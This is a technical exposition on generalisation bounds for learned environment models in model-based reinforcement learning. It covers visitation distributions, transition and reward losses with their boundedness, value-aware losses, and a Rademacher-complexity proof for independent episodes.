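# Generalisation bounds for learned environment models trained on the states an agent visits

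## Learned environment models, the states an agent visits, and model risk

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, then uses those predictions to decide what to do. For example, a robot that has pushed a few thousand objects can fit a model of pushing, try new pushes inside the model, and carry out only the one that looks best. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation, manipulation, driving and web browsing among the current uses of such models, which are often called world models. Trials inside a model take fewer resources than trials in the world, but a plan that works in a faulty model may fail outside it. It therefore matters how well a model's fit to past experience predicts its errors on future experience. Statistical learning theory addresses this question with generalisation bounds, which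 are upper limits on the expected error on new data. They depend on the error on the training data and on how rich a set of models the learner chose from.

### Episodes, policies and models

The usual setting is the episodic Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho$ over initial states, a reward function, a transition kernel $P$ and a horizon $H$. Each episode starts from a state $s_1$ drawn from $\rho$. At step $h$ the agent observes the state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h$ between 0 and 1, and the environment draws the next state from $P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$. After $H$ steps the episode ends and a new one starts. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state, and its return is the expected sum of the $H$ rewards. In some treatments of episodic problems, including *Statistical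 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the kernel can change from step to step. A single kernel covers that case too if the state includes the step number.

After $N$ episodes the agent has recorded $NH$ transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. It picks an estimated kernel and an estimated reward function, which together form a model $M$ from the model class $\mathcal M$, and computes a policy that does well in $M$. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a common method in which the agent chooses the parameters that make the recorded next states and rewards most likely, then trains the policy on transitions sampled from the model as if they were real.

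Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function in advance, but remark that this assumption is not essential. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset also assume that the real and learned environments share one reward function, while the algorithms they cover predict the reward along with the next state. A full environment model makes both predictions, and either can be wrong.

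A model class is realisable if it contains the true environment and misspecified if it does not. Even a small change to the environment can cause misspecification. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012), an agent learns to hover a simulated helicopter using linear models that predict the next state from the current state and controls. Adding a delay of one time step made the dynamics depend on something that the current state did not record, so no amount of data could make a model in the class exactly right. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of recent theory, Steier (2025) counts learning from fixed data under misspecification among the poorly understood problems. The field lacks sharp results with workable algorithms for this problem, although Ross and Bagnell's guarantees do not assume realisability.

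### Visitation distributions

How much a model's mistake matters depends on how often the agent runs into it. The step-$h$ visitation distribution of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d_h^\pi(s,a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a \mid s_1 \sim \rho,\ \pi),$$

and averaging it over the $H$ steps gives $d^\pi$. For tasks with no fixed end there is a discounted counterpart,

$$d_\gamma^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

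where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks the weight of later steps and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the horizon.

Chen and colleagues call these occupancy distributions, whereas Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, use "visitation distribution" for the stationary distribution, which the process settles into in the long run. The two distributions can differ greatly, as a small example shows.

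Take three states in a row. Every episode starts in state 1 and lasts three steps. The action "advance" moves the agent to the next state with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in place; "wait" always leaves it in place; and nothing leads out of state 3. For the policy that always advances, the probabilities are:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
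| Step 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average over the steps | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 1/2$ | 6/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

For instance, the entry for state 2 at step 3 is 1/4 + 1/4, because half of the probability in state 1 moves to state 2 and half of the probability in state 2 stays there. This policy eventually reaches state 3 and remains there, but a three-step episode spends on average only a twelfth of its time in state 3.

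An agent seldom gathers all its data with one policy. If it used $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$, one per episode, the distribution behind its data is the average

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose half of the episodes in the example come from always advancing and half from always waiting. Then $\bar d$ assigns probability 12/24 to waiting in state 1, and 7/24, 4/24 and 1/24 to advancing in states 1, 2 and 3. It assigns probability 0 to waiting in state 2.

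### Risk, empirical risk and the form of the theorem

A loss $\ell(M; s,a,r,s')$ scores the model's prediction against a single transition. Which loss to use is a separate matter; let it lie between 0 and 1. The risk of $M$ under a distribution $d$ is its expected loss when the state-action pair comes from $d$ and the environment supplies the reward and the next state:

$$L_d(M) = \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d}\ \mathbb E_{r,s'}\big[\ell(M; s,a,r,s')\big].$$

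The empirical risk $\hat L_N(M)$ is the average loss over the $NH$ recorded transitions. The excess risk under $d$ is $L_d(M)$ minus the risk of the true environment under $d$. When the model class is misspecified, subtracting the risk of the best model in the class is often more useful.

Suppose the agent in the example knows the rewards, and the loss is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities of the three states and the vector with a 1 at the state that actually came next. Consider a model $M$ that is right everywhere except in state 2, where it predicts that advancing always succeeds and that waiting sends the agent back to state 1. Under $\bar d$ the true environment has risk 11/96, because even the correct probabilities cannot predict the outcome of a random transition with certainty. The model has risk 15/96, so its excess risk is 1/24.

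Now suppose that the record holds a single episode, in which the agent always advanced and went straight from 1 to 2 to 3. On those three transitions the average loss of $M$ is 1/12, while that of the true environment is 1/6. The wrong model fits better! An agent that chose between the two by fit alone would choose wrongly, although under the distribution of that very policy the true environment has the lower risk, 11/48 against 15/48. The more candidates a class contains, the likelier it is that one of them fits by luck, and a bound has to allow for that. Hence the form of the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, every $M$ in the class satisfies

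$$L_{\bar d}(M) \;\le\; \hat L_N(M) + \mathrm{Comp}_N(\mathcal M) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Risk is at most the empirical risk plus a complexity term and a confidence term. The complexity term measures how rich the model class is, typically by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the class can fit random plus and minus signs. The confidence term accounts for the chance $\delta$ that the sample is unrepresentative, and $c$ is a constant. The inequality has to hold for all models at once because the agent picks its model after seeing the data.

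Ross and Bagnell instead split a fitted model's expected error into a modelling error, which even the best model in the class would make, and a generalisation error, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ with the number $m$ of independently sampled transitions. The modelling error is zero in the realisable case, but if the class is misspecified, it remains however much data the agent collects.

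Zhu and colleagues use an identity in which the gap between a policy's true return and the return predicted by the model is a sum of one-step errors, each averaged over the policy's own visitation distribution in the real environment. The simulation lemma turns this identity into an inequality. Error is therefore measured on average over visited states rather than at the worst state, because a model can be very inaccurate in states the policy never visits without making the predicted return less accurate.

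### New environments and value functions

Two related bodies of work use much the same formula for different quantities. One concerns how well an agent trained in several environments performs in another. In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (2021), $N$ is the number of sampled decision processes, and the empirical risk is an average over them. An agent could know all of those environments perfectly and still do badly in a new one. The same question arises for learned models, and *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports their prediction errors separately for training and test environments. In the theorem above, the environment stays the same and only the transitions are new.

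The other body of work bounds errors in a value function, which gives the expected return from a state or an action. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) average the state distributions of all the training policies. They show that the expected value under this averaged distribution exceeds the sample average by at most twice a Rademacher complexity plus a confidence term. The bound has the same form, but its functions are optimal action values, which can be as large as $H$, so the confidence term is multiplied by $H$. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) also uses Rademacher complexity for value learning.

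A bound on a model's transition error does not simply replace a bound on its value error, or vice versa. If two states offer the same rewards and the same future, a model that confuses them gets the transition kernel wrong but still gives exact values. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the total variation distance between the kernels is 1, the maximum, and every policy's value is still exact. Conversely, they show that an arbitrarily small transition error can change which action looks best.

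### Three departures from independent sampling

If the $NH$ transitions were independent draws from $\bar d$, the theorem would be a standard result with $NH$ in place of $N$. Trajectories violate this assumption in three ways, and each needs its own fix.

Successive states are correlated. Suppose an environment places the agent in one of two rooms at random at the start of each episode and keeps it there. A thousand steps in one room provide no information about the other, so ten episodes of a thousand steps each contain only ten independent draws of the room. One remedy is to treat each episode as a single observation, since each one starts afresh. The alternative is to assume mixing, which means that the distant future of a trajectory is nearly independent of its present. *Entanglement as a Structural Complexity Axis* (2026), for example, divides the sample size by a factor proportional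 to the time the process takes to mix. The mixing assumption fails in the two-room environment because the agent never changes rooms within an episode.

Later policies depend on earlier data. Suppose that the agent in the three-state example always advances in its first episode, and that if all three attempts fail it waits in every later episode. With probability 1/8, its estimate of the chance of advancing then stays at 0 however many episodes follow, although the true chance is 1/2. The theorem can still hold, because advancing then makes up only a share $1/N$ of $\bar d$, but a proof for independent episodes no longer applies, and $\bar d$ itself has become random. Qian and colleagues assume that the states reached in different episodes are independent, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that learns as it goes. The usual remedy is to replace concentration inequalities for independent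 sums with those for martingales, which are running sums whose next increment averages zero given the past. These inequalities can be used for the online algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse because each episode's policy depends only on earlier episodes, so the next transition is still a fresh draw given the past.

The policy that the agent finally runs visits other states. Suppose the agent switches to a policy that advances from state 1 and waits in state 2. It spends 5/12 of its time waiting in state 2, where the model $M$ is completely wrong, so the excess risk of $M$ under the new policy is 5/12, ten times its excess risk under $\bar d$. Further episodes of the old kind would never expose the mistake, since they contain no instance of waiting in state 2. Ross and Bagnell observe that planning can make the problem worse, because a model may badly underestimate costs where data are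 scarce, and a planner looking for low costs will steer the agent towards those states.

Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022) found this mismatch in practice in *Live in the Moment*. They trained a widely used model-based method on four simulated robots and compared the model's prediction error on data from all past policies with its error on a thousand new samples from the current policy. The error was higher on the current policy's samples, and training the model to convergence on all the stored data did not noticeably reduce the error on new data. Their networks were small (four layers with 200 units each), so limited capacity may account for part of the gap. To address the mismatch, one can either assume coverage, which limits how much more often the new policy visits any state-action pair than it appears in the data, or collect fresh data from the new policy. At each iteration, Ross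 and Bagnell collect about half of their new transitions by running the latest policy and the rest from a fixed exploration distribution.

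## Loss functions for transitions and rewards, and why they must be bounded

The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1. Learners usually fit a transition kernel by minimising the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed next state. This loss has no upper limit. Most planning guarantees use total variation distance, which an agent generally cannot compute from its data. Much of the theory of model learning therefore consists of using the log loss to bound total variation distance while keeping the loss finite.

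### Five distances between next-state distributions

Fix a state and an action. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the next state and $Q$ the model's. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-Q(s')|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{Q(s')},$$

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q)=\sum_{s'}\Big(\sqrt{P(s')}-\sqrt{Q(s')}\Big)^2,\qquad \mathrm{Sq}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big(P(s')-Q(s')\big)^2.$$

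Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to an event that has positive probability under $P$. The squared Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 2 (some authors halve it), and $\mathrm{Sq}$ is the squared error of the probabilities. The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $P$ into $Q$, so it is the only one of these that depends on how far apart the states are.

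In the three-state example, advancing from state 1 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose neighbouring states are one unit apart, model A predicts (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and model B predicts (1/4, 3/4, 0).

| Distance from the truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| KL divergence | 0.347 | 0.144 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.293 | 0.068 |
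| Squared error | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Total variation and squared error are the same for both models. The other three losses are lower for B, which never predicts the impossible jump to state 3. KL is also asymmetric, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite for model A.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect the inequalities that link these quantities:

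$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Hel}^2\le \mathrm{TV}\le \mathrm{Hel},\qquad \mathrm{Hel}^2\le \mathrm{KL},\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The last inequality is Pinsker's. For model A it gives 0.25 ≤ 0.416. $W_1$ lies between the total variation times the smallest distance between two states and the total variation times the largest. KL has no upper bound in terms of total variation, because a model can be close to the truth in total variation and still give probability zero to a rare event, which makes KL infinite.

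Squared error satisfies $\mathrm{Sq}\le\mathrm{TV}^2\le \tfrac{S}{2}\,\mathrm{Sq}$, where $S$ is the number of states. The factor $S$ is a serious weakness. If the true distribution is uniform over a thousand states and the model's is uniform over a thousand others, the model predicts only states that cannot occur, yet $\mathrm{Sq}$ is only 0.001.

Theorems use total variation to measure model error because it bounds the error in expected value for every bounded value function at once. If values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, replacing $P$ by $Q$ changes the expected value of the next state by at most $V_{\max}\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) applies the same fact to whole episodes. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the model's predicted return is off by at most the total variation between the real and modelled distributions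 of trajectories, which is at most their Hellinger distance.

### What a single next state reveals

In a large environment an agent seldom sees the same state and action twice, so it has one draw $s'$ from $P$ to set against the whole distribution $Q$. For the log loss $-\log Q(s')$ one draw is enough, because

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[-\log Q(s')\big]=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{Ent}(P),$$

where the entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(P)=-\sum_{s'} P(s')\log P(s')$ does not depend on the model. Averaged over many transitions, the log loss therefore ranks models by KL divergence. The squared loss used earlier in the three-state example works the same way, with $\mathrm{Sq}$ in place of KL.

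Total variation has no such formula. Replacing $P$ with a point mass at $s'$ gives the loss $1-Q(s')$, but minimising this loss can favour the wrong model. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A model that gives heads probability $q$ has an average loss of $0.6-0.2q$, which is smallest at $q=1$, so the learner would conclude that the coin always lands heads.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*. Their result covers Wasserstein distances, which include total variation for a coin with outcomes 0 and 1. For any number of draws per comparison, there is a random coin for which the best-scoring model is deterministic. In their test on predicting a song's release year, minimising the sampled Wasserstein loss gave significantly worse predictions. They recommend the Cramér distance,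 which squares the gap between cumulative distribution functions, because it accounts for how far apart outcomes are and does not have this bias.

An agent can sometimes estimate the L1 distance between a model's predictions and the real transitions directly from data. Ross and Bagnell point out that if the candidate models are deterministic and the states finite in number, this distance is exactly twice the probability of predicting the wrong next state, which the agent can estimate by counting its errors. *FLAMBE* (2020) describes a more general method that compares every pair of candidate models. For each pair, it takes the set of next states to which the first model gives more probability than the second, and measures how often the real next state falls in that set. These frequencies are enough to control total variation, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number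 of models, so in practice learners minimise log loss and use an inequality to bound total variation.

### Raw loss and excess loss

Pinsker's inequality applies to the KL divergence, which is the excess log loss. The raw log loss also includes the entropy, which measures the environment's own randomness. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin has a log loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Putting this number into Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.589 on the total variation, which is actually 0, and more data would not tighten the bound. With continuous states, the bound can even be false, because the entropy of a density can be negative, which makes the raw loss smaller than the KL divergence.

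The entropy cancels when the agent compares models on the same transitions, but not when it also chooses what to predict. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) considers agents that compress each observation into a latent state and learn to predict the next latent state. A high loss can then come from a bad model, or from a good model of a compression that keeps more of the environment's randomness. The agent cannot tell which, and it can lower the loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict.

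### What boundedness does

Suppose $n$ independent losses lie in an interval of length $B$. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss exceeds the average by at most $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. Replacing one of the $n$ observations changes the average by at most $B/n$, so $B$ limits the effect of any single observation. Proofs for a whole model class apply this limit to the largest gap between risk and empirical risk in the class, so they need a bounded function class, meaning that all the losses lie in the same finite interval.

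Suppose an action leads to state B with probability 0.001 and otherwise to state A, and a model gives B probability $10^{-12}$. The model's expected log loss is 0.028, because the loss is 27.6 whenever B occurs. But with probability 0.37, B never appears in 1,000 independent trials, and the average log loss is then practically zero. As the model's probability for B approaches zero, its expected log loss grows without limit, although its total variation distance from the true distribution stays at about 0.001. The 37% of samples without B still give an average loss near zero, so no finite correction to the empirical risk covers all such models with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to the original model, with loss bound $B=27.6$, but its correction is 1.07, almost forty times the expected log loss.

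One fix is to allow only models that give every next state at least some minimum probability. A floor of $10^{-4}$ caps the loss at 9.2 and cuts Hoeffding's correction to 0.36. But the class then excludes deterministic environments. The floor also cannot exceed $1/S$ with $S$ states, so for a million states the cap is at least 13.8.

Another way to bound the loss is to mix the model with a uniform distribution, replacing $Q$ by $(1-\alpha)Q+\alpha/S$, which caps the loss at $\log(S/\alpha)$. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this for models that predict the next word fragment, and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also uses it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives the best $\alpha$ for a bound that multiplies the cap by a constant $C$. This $\alpha$ is roughly $C/(1+C)$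 when $S$ is large, and mixing and the cap together add at most $C\log S+\sqrt{2C}$ to the bound. In the example, $S=2$ and $C=0.039$, so the exact formula gives $\alpha=0.075$. The fit worsens by at most 0.04, and Hoeffding's correction falls to 0.13.

The guarantee then applies to the mixture. That matters more for planning than for scoring text, because 98% of 50-step episodes simulated with this mixture would include at least one uniformly random jump. The agent can plan with the original $Q$ instead and add $\alpha$ to its bound on total variation.

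Clipping replaces the loss with the smaller of $-\log Q(s')$ and a cap. This doesn't change the model, but it can rank a wrong model above the true distribution. With a cap of 5, the true distribution in the example has an expected loss of 0.0060, while the $10^{-12}$ model has an expected loss of 0.0050. Once an outcome is rare enough for its loss to reach the cap, a model that assigns it zero probability can have a lower expected loss than one that assigns it the true probability.

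The fourth repair does without a cap. Let $X=\tfrac12\log\big(P(s')/Q(s')\big)$, half the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. Then

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[e^{-X}\big]=\sum_{s'}\sqrt{P(s')Q(s')}=1-\tfrac12\mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q),$$

which lies between 0 and 1 however small $Q(s')$ becomes. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this identity with an exponential-moment inequality. For one fixed model and $n$ transitions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

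$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Hel}^2_i\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{P(s'_i)}{Q(s'_i)}+\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{Hel}^2_i$ is the squared distance at the $i$-th state and action. A tiny $Q(s'_i)$ can only make the right-hand side larger, so it does no harm. If the rare transition never shows up, the left-hand side hardly notices: in the example $\mathrm{Hel}^2$ is 0.001. For a model that fits 1,000 transitions at least as well as the truth does, the inequality gives $\mathrm{Hel}^2\le 0.006$ at 95% confidence, and hence a total variation of at most 0.08. The correction shrinks like $1/n$, where Hoeffding's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Extended to all the models in a class, this is the maximum-likelihood theorem, which belongs with policies that depend on earlier data.

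The argument holds only if the class contains a model that fits about as well as the truth. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without such a model, minimising log loss can lead to arbitrarily bad models. Suppose the class contains only two models of the action above, one that gives B zero probability and one that gives A and B equal probability. A single visit to B gives the first model infinite loss, so the learner picks the second, even though its total variation from the truth is 0.499 and the first model's is only 0.001.

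*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a bound for misspecified classes with an added term of $2\log(1+\chi^2)$ for the best model in the class, where $\chi^2=\sum_{s'}(P(s')-Q(s'))^2/Q(s')$. For the $10^{-12}$ model that term is 27.6, far above 2, the largest possible squared Hellinger distance. Rohatgi and colleagues fix the log loss by smoothing, but their method needs the true probabilities at each step, which may be available when one model learns to imitate another but are not available to an agent learning its environment. They also analyse the $\rho$-estimator, which gets within a constant factor of the best squared Hellinger distance in the class but requires an impractical min–max optimisation. For a class that may be misspecified, mixing with a uniform distribution looks like the best of these options, because it changes each model by a known amount.

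### Gaussian models and rewards

When states are vectors of real numbers, a common choice is a network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each coordinate. The log loss for one coordinate is

$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed and known, this loss is squared error up to constants. If the variance is learned, the loss is unbounded above and below. A network that predicts one transition exactly can send the loss to minus infinity by shrinking $\sigma$. A floor on $\sigma$ still allows large losses. If coordinates lie between 0 and 1, the squared-error term can reach 50 when the floor is 0.1, and 5,000 when it is 0.01. With a floor of 0.01, mixing in a uniform density on the same interval with weight 0.01 reduces the loss's range to about 8.

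Many practical methods train a deterministic prediction $f(s,a)$ instead of a distribution, using the squared distance to the observed next state as the loss. Jiang notes that a small squared error does not imply a small total variation. In the three-state example, the best such prediction for advancing from state 1 is 1.5, a state that does not exist, and its total variation from the true distribution is 1. Two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.001 and means 0.01 apart have a total variation within a millionth of 1, although their Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Squared error is enough under the smoothness assumption that the model's value function changes little between nearby states.

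Squared and absolute errors are bounded if rewards and predictions both lie between 0 and 1. Squared error is the safer choice for random rewards because it is minimised by the mean, and expected returns are sums of mean rewards, whereas absolute error is minimised by the median. If an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, a learner that minimises absolute error predicts 0 instead of the mean, 0.4. The expected squared error includes the variance of the reward, which no model can remove.

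Rewards need only be sub-Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than being bounded. A reward $r$ with mean $m$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda(r-m)}]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ independent such rewards exceeds its mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$. A reward in $[0,B]$ satisfies the condition with $\sigma=B/2$, which recovers Hoeffding's inequality, and Gaussian noise satisfies it although it is unbounded. However, the square of a sub-Gaussian error has heavier tails, so bounds on squared loss have an extra term of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$.

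A bounded reward loss can still miss important errors on states that only the model generates. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, describes a shooting game in which a flawed model produces garbled images of an exploding target. Data from the real game don't determine the correct reward for such an image, so a reward function that is perfect on every real state may assign it any reward.

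### Value-aware losses and the MuZero loss

A planner that works with value functions needs only the expected value of the next state. The value-aware loss of Farahmand and co-authors therefore measures

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s')-Q(s')\big)V(s')\Big|$$

for the value functions $V$ that the planner might use. As Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, explains, this is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$ times the largest absolute value of $V$, and it can be far smaller. If $V$ is constant, every model scores zero. If the worst case runs over all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the loss equals $W_1$.

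The original version uses the worst $V$ in a class, which is generally a hard min–max problem. Farahmand's iterative version refits the model at each round of planning to the current $V$, minimising the squared gap between $V(s')$ and its expectation under $Q$. One observed next state is enough, because the environment's noise adds only a variance that does not depend on $Q$. The loss is also bounded whenever $V$ is, whatever probabilities the model assigns. For example, if $V$ is 1 at A and 0 at B, the $10^{-12}$ model has a value error of 0.001. Farahmand proves that, for independent data, a fixed $V$ and a convex model class, the expected squared value error is at most that of the best model in the class plus a term of order $V_{\max}^2\, n^{-1/(1+\beta)}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for richer classes. However, a model fitted to one value function may be badly wrong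 for another.

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model, popularised a related loss. In the simplified form that Jiang studies, the learner starts from a recorded state, replays the recorded actions inside the model, and compares predicted with recorded rewards, so the model never has to predict an image. In Jiang's counterexample, the first action leads to state A or state C with probability 1/2 each, whatever the agent does. In A, the action "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0. In C the rewards are swapped, and in a third state, B, both actions give 1/2. The recorded actions are random. The true model samples A or C independently of what really happened, so its predicted reward is wrong by 1 half the time and its expected squared error is 1/2. A model that always predicts B is wrong by 1/2 every time, which gives a squared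 error of only 1/4. Minimising the loss therefore favours the wrong model even with infinite data. That model predicts a return of 1/2 for the policy "left in A, right in C", whose true return is 1.

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of failure to the model's own sampling noise. Using a single sample from the model in place of its expectation adds the variance of the model's predictions to the loss, which favours models with too little randomness. They subtract an estimate of that variance, which requires at least two samples from the model. In Jiang's example, this correction lowers the true model's loss only to 1/4, the same as the other model's, because both models predict an average reward of 1/2 for every fixed sequence of actions. A value-aware loss that uses the optimal values distinguishes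 the two models, because A and C are each worth 1 and B is worth only 1/2.

Deterministic models avoid the sampling noise, but in Jiang's second counterexample the environment is deterministic too. Each of the $H$ steps offers "left" or "right". In the real environment, the state never depends on past actions, and the final reward is 1 if the last action was "left" and 0 otherwise. In the wrong model, the state records every action, and the rewards match the real ones unless all $H$ actions were "right", in which case the model predicts 100. An episode of random actions has this sequence with probability $2^{-H}$, about one in a million for $H=20$, so the reward loss will almost never distinguish the wrong model from the real environment. The log loss on next states becomes infinite the first time the agent goes right, because the wrong model gave the observed next state probability zero.

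## Empirical error plus complexity when episodes are independent

The theorem is easiest to prove when no policy depends on the data. Suppose an experimenter lists $N$ policies in advance, and the agent runs each for one episode. For a fixed step $h$, we keep only the transition recorded at that step, so episode $i$ gives a single observation $z_i=(s,a,r,s')$. The observations are independent because each episode starts afresh and no policy depends on another episode, but they may have different distributions. Let $D_i$ be the distribution of $z_i$, where the state-action pair is drawn from $d_h^{\pi_i}$ and the environment generates the reward and the next state.

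### The average visitation distribution

Let the loss lie between 0 and $B$, and let $\hat L_h(M)=\frac1N\sum_i \ell(M;z_i)$ be the empirical risk at step $h$. Its expected value is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb E_{z\sim D_i}\big[\ell(M;z)\big]=L_{\bar d_h}(M),\qquad \bar d_h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_h^{\pi_i}.$$

The two sides are equal because the environment responds to each state-action pair in the same way in every episode. The policies only change how often each pair occurs, so averaging the expected losses is equivalent to averaging those frequencies. The sample therefore estimates the risk under the average visitation distribution, which may differ from the distribution of every policy on the list.

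In the three-state example, suppose again that the agent always advances in half of the episodes and always waits in the other half. At step 2, $\bar d_2$ gives probability 1/2 to waiting in state 1 and 1/4 each to advancing in states 1 and 2. The fixed split even makes the sample less variable than $N$ independent draws from $\bar d_2$, since exactly half of the observations come from waiting. In general, the variance of the average loss is no larger for independent draws from $D_1,\dots,D_N$ than for $N$ independent draws from their mixture.

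### The proof

The proof controls the largest amount by which risk exceeds empirical risk anywhere in the class:

$$\Phi(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\big[L_{\bar d_h}(M)-\hat L_h(M)\big].$$

Begin with how far $\Phi$ can stray from its own average. Replacing one observation changes every model's empirical risk by at most $B/N$, so it changes $\Phi$ by at most $B/N$ too. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with such bounded differences, then gives

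$$\Pr\big(\Phi-\mathbb E\Phi\ge\varepsilon\big)\le \exp\!\big(-2N\varepsilon^2/B^2\big).$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta/H$ gives $\varepsilon=B\sqrt{\log(H/\delta)/(2N)}$. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) point out in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* that McDiarmid's inequality requires independent observations but not identically distributed ones.

It remains to bound $\mathbb E\Phi$. Imagine a second set of episodes, run with the same list of policies, and let $z_i'$ be the observation from the repeat of episode $i$. Nobody collects this "ghost sample"; it is a device of the proof. Because $z_i'$ also has distribution $D_i$, the risk $L_{\bar d_h}(M)$ is the expected average loss on the ghost sample. The supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum, so

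$$\mathbb E\Phi\le \mathbb E\,\sup_{M}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\ell(M;z_i')-\ell(M;z_i)\big].$$

Now exchange $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for one episode. They have the same distribution and are independent of each other and of everything else, so the expectation stays the same, while the $i$-th bracket changes sign. One may therefore multiply each bracket by an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 1/2 each. Splitting the bracket into its two halves leaves two copies of the same quantity:

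$$\mathbb E\Phi\le 2\,\mathfrak R_h,\qquad \mathfrak R_h=\mathbb E\,\sup_{M}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(M;z_i).$$

This $\mathfrak R_h$ is the Rademacher complexity of the loss class, the set of functions $z\mapsto\ell(M;z)$ for $M$ in $\mathcal M$.

The proof never exchanges observations from different episodes, so it doesn't matter that exchanging an episode that always waits with one that always advances would change the expectation. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives the same proof for data that arrive in blocks, each with its own distribution, and notes that only each point and its ghost must have the same distribution. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) credits the version for identically distributed data to Koltchinskii and Panchenko and to Bartlett and Mendelson.

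Each step $h$ fails with probability at most $\delta/H$, so the chance that any of the $H$ steps fails is at most $\delta$. This last argument, the union bound, holds however strongly the steps of an episode depend on one another. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $M$ and every step $h$ satisfy

$$L_{\bar d_h}(M)\;\le\;\hat L_h(M)+2\,\mathfrak R_h+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(H/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

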